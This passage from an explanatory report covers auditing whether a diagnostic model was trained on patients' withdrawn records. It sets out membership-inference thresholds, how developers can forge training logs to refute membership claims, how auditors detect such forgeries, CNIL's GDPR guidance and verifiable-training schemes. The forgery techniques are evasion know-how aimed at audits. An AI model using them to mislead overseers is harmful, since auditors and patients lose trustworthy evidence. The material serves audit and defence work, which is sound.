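Suppose the base rate π is 10%, so the first factor is 9. If a flag only leads someone to look up a record number in a log, missing a member might be 100 times as bad as a wasted search. The auditor should then flag any record with a likelihood ratio above 0.09, including many whose scores are weak evidence of non-membership. If a flag leads to a public accusation, a false accusation might be 19 times as bad as a miss. The likelihood ratio then has to exceed 171, which corresponds to a 95% chance of membership.

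A certificate of removal needs a threshold at the other end of the scale, set by how often the auditor is willing to clear a record that is still there. For the lupus patient, whose scores average 1.0 without her record and 3.5 with it, the three uses give these thresholds:

| Use | Rule | Error if the developer removed her record | Error if the developer kept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | Investigate above 1.29 | 39% chance of a needless search | 1.3% chance of a miss |
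| Accusation | Accuse above 4.31 | 0.05% chance of a false accusation | 79% chance of a miss |
| Certificate | Clear below 1.86 | 20% chance of not clearing her | 5% chance of a false certificate |

Her actual score was 3.48, so the auditor should look into her case but neither accuse the developer nor certify that her record is gone. The 0.05% rate also relies on the far tail of a fitted curve. An auditor would need about 6,000 comparison records with no false positives to support a rate that low by counting. The hospital and the developer should settle the thresholds before anyone sees a score.

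### How a developer can contest a finding

A developer can argue that the comparison patients differ from the withdrawn ones, that the base rate is too high, or that a flag disappears when the auditor retrains the shadow models. It can also run the test on lookalikes of the flagged records, as in Rezaei and Liu's imagined court case, or search its data for near-copies of those records. The auditor should give the developer the code, the threshold and the comparison records so that it can make these checks, under an agreement that protects the patients.

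A developer can answer a membership claim most directly with a training log that does not contain the disputed record. The log lists the batch of records used at each step and the model's weights afterwards. A verifier can load the weights from one step, repeat the next step with the listed batch, and check that the result matches the log within a small tolerance. An honest developer who kept such a log can hand it over, but a dishonest one can forge it by swapping batches, as Thudi and colleagues showed. In *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023) turned this forgery into a way to refute membership claims.

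For each batch that contains the disputed record, the developer draws 200 random batches from the remaining data and substitutes the one whose effect on the weights would have been closest to the original's. Kong and colleagues call the new log a proof of repudiation. Every step in it must be reproducible within the tolerance, and the resulting model must be so close to the real one that membership tests give the same results on both.

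They tried this on a classifier of handwritten digits and two CIFAR-10 classifiers, using five membership tests. By their count, it worked for at least 98.8% of the digits and 87.8% of the photographs. LiRA's result for the disputed photograph differed between the original and forged models in at most 0.63% of cases. They also checked how often each record appeared in the forged batches and found nothing that would reveal the forgery.

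Kong and colleagues conclude that a membership claim can't succeed in court, because the forged log raises a reasonable doubt. This conclusion is too strong, because the log shows only that the developer could have trained the model without the record. If an innocent developer can always produce such a log, and a guilty one can do so for 87.8% of records, the log multiplies the odds that the developer used the record by 0.878, which hardly changes them. Reasonable doubt is also the standard for criminal trials, while civil courts usually decide which account is more probable.

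The method fails for outliers, because no other batch has a similar effect on the weights. Kong and colleagues prove this for a simple model, logistic regression, when the disputed record has a feature that no combination of the others can reproduce. The forged dataset is also one record smaller than the real one, so an auditor who knows the real size can reject it.

### Checking a training log

An auditor can also expose a forged log by repeating its steps. Even an honest log will not match perfectly, because graphics processors may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured these errors on four small models and compared them with the errors from forged batches. When a forger replaced an entire batch, the errors were at least 10,000 times the largest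 from an honest log in standard 32-bit arithmetic. With bfloat16, a less precise number format, they were still 100 times as large.

Replacing a single record is harder to detect. The errors ranged from about ten to nearly 100,000 times the size of honest errors, though with bfloat16 they were sometimes no larger. Forging worked best when the model already had a low loss on the record, because the record then had little effect on the weights. Early in training, when losses are high, the forger often could not find a good substitute.

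The auditor has to set the tolerance carefully. In one example from Suliman and colleagues, an auditor's hardware produces errors of about 10⁻⁸, so the auditor uses that figure as the limit. This wrongly rejects an honest log made on a different processor, where the error can reach 10⁻⁶. When Suliman and colleagues used the same hardware and software and turned off the automatic tuning that changes the order of calculations, the error was exactly zero. They think demanding zero error is unrealistic in general but may be necessary for medical models. The hospital could therefore require the developer to train with this tuning off and to keep the hardware and random seeds available for an audit.

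Repeating every step takes as much computation as the original training. *SciCheck* (2026) analyses a cheaper check, in which the verifier reruns k randomly chosen segments of a log that the trainer can no longer change. If the trainer made up a share s of the segments, then:

P(the log passes) ≤ (1 − s)ᵏ

With ten checks, a log that is 10% fabricated passes at most 35% of the time, and one that is half fabricated passes at most 0.1% of the time.

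A forged log that hides one patient's record changes far fewer training steps than one that hides many records. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Kong and colleagues, each photograph was used in 20 of about 10,000 steps. An auditor would have to rerun about 1,400 random steps to have a 95% chance of including one forged to hide a single photograph, and might still not recognise the forgery. Hiding 1,000 of the 50,000 records would alter about 87% of the steps, so ten random checks would almost certainly include a forged one. Checking a log is therefore much more likely to show that a developer ignored a large deletion request than that the developer kept one patient's record.

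Other work tries to make forgery harder. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes defences against forgers who control which batches the training code draws, and against those who replace a record with its nearest neighbour of the same class. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) shows that only a small share of possible records could replace a given one without noticeably changing an update. But it analyses only a single training step, and a forger might make an error at one step and correct it later.

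A training log also reveals every other patient's record to whoever checks it. Kong and colleagues suggest using a trusted third party or a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs.

### What the French regulator asks for

Regulators also have reasons to want membership tests. *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (5 January 2026), from the French data protection authority CNIL, explains when EU data protection law applies to a trained model. If the developer trained the model on personal data, the law applies unless the likelihood of identifying people from it is "insignificant". The developer must consider all the means someone is reasonably likely to use, including unauthorised direct access to the model.

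A developer who concludes that the law does not apply must document the analysis and be able to show it to the authority. In most cases, the documentation must include the results of attacks on the model. Signs that a model needs testing include rare or duplicated records, many parameters relative to the amount of data, overfitting, fine-tuning on personal data, and training without differential privacy. One sign can be enough, and testing may still be necessary when none is present. In an example from CNIL, a model that predicts lung cancer from pollution data needs testing because a few patients come from underrepresented areas. The diagnostic model with the lupus patient would probably need testing for the same reason.

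Membership inference is one of the tests the guidance suggests. Others include trying to make the model repeat training data, trying to extract or reconstruct records, and measuring how much the model's architecture can memorise. CNIL recommends starting with easy attacks and moving on to harder ones, and warns that a model that resists one type of attack may not resist another. The developer decides which tests are suitable, given the state of the art and the realistic threats.

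For this purpose, a missed detection is the more dangerous error, because a developer could test a model with a weak attack and then call it anonymous. Knolle and colleagues' results imply that an average near chance would not be enough to establish anonymity either. The guidance also addresses a different question from the hospital's, because a model could have an insignificant likelihood of identifying anyone even though its developer trained it on records that patients had withdrawn.

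If a developer claims that a system built around a non-anonymous model falls outside the law, attack tests on that system are always necessary. CNIL also tells developers to recheck their conclusions as attacks improve. If someone extracts personal data, the developer may have to notify the authority within 72 hours, and the authority can require the developer to retrain or withdraw the model.

### PANAME, a shared set of tests

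Running these attacks takes skills that many developers lack, and most of the available code was written for research papers. In June 2025, CNIL and three partners announced PANAME (Privacy Auditing of AI Models), an 18-month project to build a common software library for privacy tests (CNIL, *PANAME*, 2025). PEReN, a government centre for digital expertise, is the main developer. ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, contributes its knowledge of attacks, and the IPoP research project leads the scientific work. The partners plan to release all or part of the library as open source.

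In early 2026, CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt (AMI)* (2026) invited companies, public bodies and laboratories in the EU to test the library on their own models, without payment. A launch workshop was scheduled for 13 April, and publication of the library was planned for autumn 2026. On the application form, applicants state whether they could supply shadow models and, if not, whether the obstacle is computing power, code or software. Their answers could show whether tests like LiRA are practical outside research laboratories.

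Participants must make sure that nobody bases a decision about an individual on the test results. This condition comes from the legal basis for the trial, which treats the tests as scientific research, but the current limits of the methods also justify it. For an easy case like the pneumonia patient, confidence close to 100% would be almost no evidence that a model has seen the record, although an appendix to the call describes it as a strong sign. The appendix then explains how to check this first impression with shadow models, and an auditor using the library should do so.

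### Evidence from the training process

Comparing the developer's file list with the withdrawn record numbers would have revealed all 100 records that the developer kept by mistake, while the membership test found only 40. An auditor should therefore ask for the data inventory, the list of files the training job opened, and the deletion log before relying on the test's scores. A membership test is most useful when these documents are missing or the auditor has reason to distrust them.

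Current transparency laws do not give the hospital such documents. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares what these laws are meant to achieve with what they make developers disclose. California's AB 2013 and the EU AI Act require general descriptions of training data. People who want to find out whether a developer used their data would need to submit a record and receive a yes or no answer, but no current policy requires developers to offer this. Someone would also have to check the answer against the real training data.

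A truthful answer can still mislead if the search covers only exact text, because it would miss a paraphrase of a discharge summary or a copy with corrected spelling. Shen and colleagues therefore call for membership tests and disclosure rules with fewer false negatives, so that a developer's report that it did not use some data is probably true. Loosening a test's threshold would reduce false negatives but increase false accusations. Avoiding that increase requires a more powerful test or better access to the training data.

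The developer can also create evidence during training that it can't rewrite later. *ReplayAudit* (2026) proposes this for fine-tuning by an outside company. The company seals its training records before it learns which parts an auditor will rerun. The design does not protect against an auditor who colludes with the company.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) extends the idea to training large language models from scratch. At every update, a separate program records compact fingerprints of the weights and the batch of data. It links each entry cryptographically to the previous one, so a later change would break the chain. It also reruns a random sample of updates to check that the recorded data produced the recorded weights. The certificate lets a verifier ask whether a sample was in the training data.

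They tested the system on models with between 100 million and 2 billion parameters. For the largest, the system made training take up to 1.19 times as long and use up to 1.11 times as much memory. For comparison, they cite a zero-knowledge proof system that needs up to about a second per update for a model with only 10 million parameters. With reruns of 1% of updates, their system detected undeclared changes to the training data almost every time, as long as the changes were large enough to matter for deliberately poisoning a model.

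One patient's record is a much smaller change. If a developer secretly used it in 20 updates, a 1% sample would include at least one of them only about 18% of the time. Unless the verifier can see the training data, the certificate also doesn't protect against a developer who falsely claims to have left out a record, so the hospital would need a trusted inspector. The practical version assumes that the developer can't copy or alter a disguised program running on its own machines. The program has to run during training, so the developer can't provide a certificate for the diagnostic model that clinics already use.
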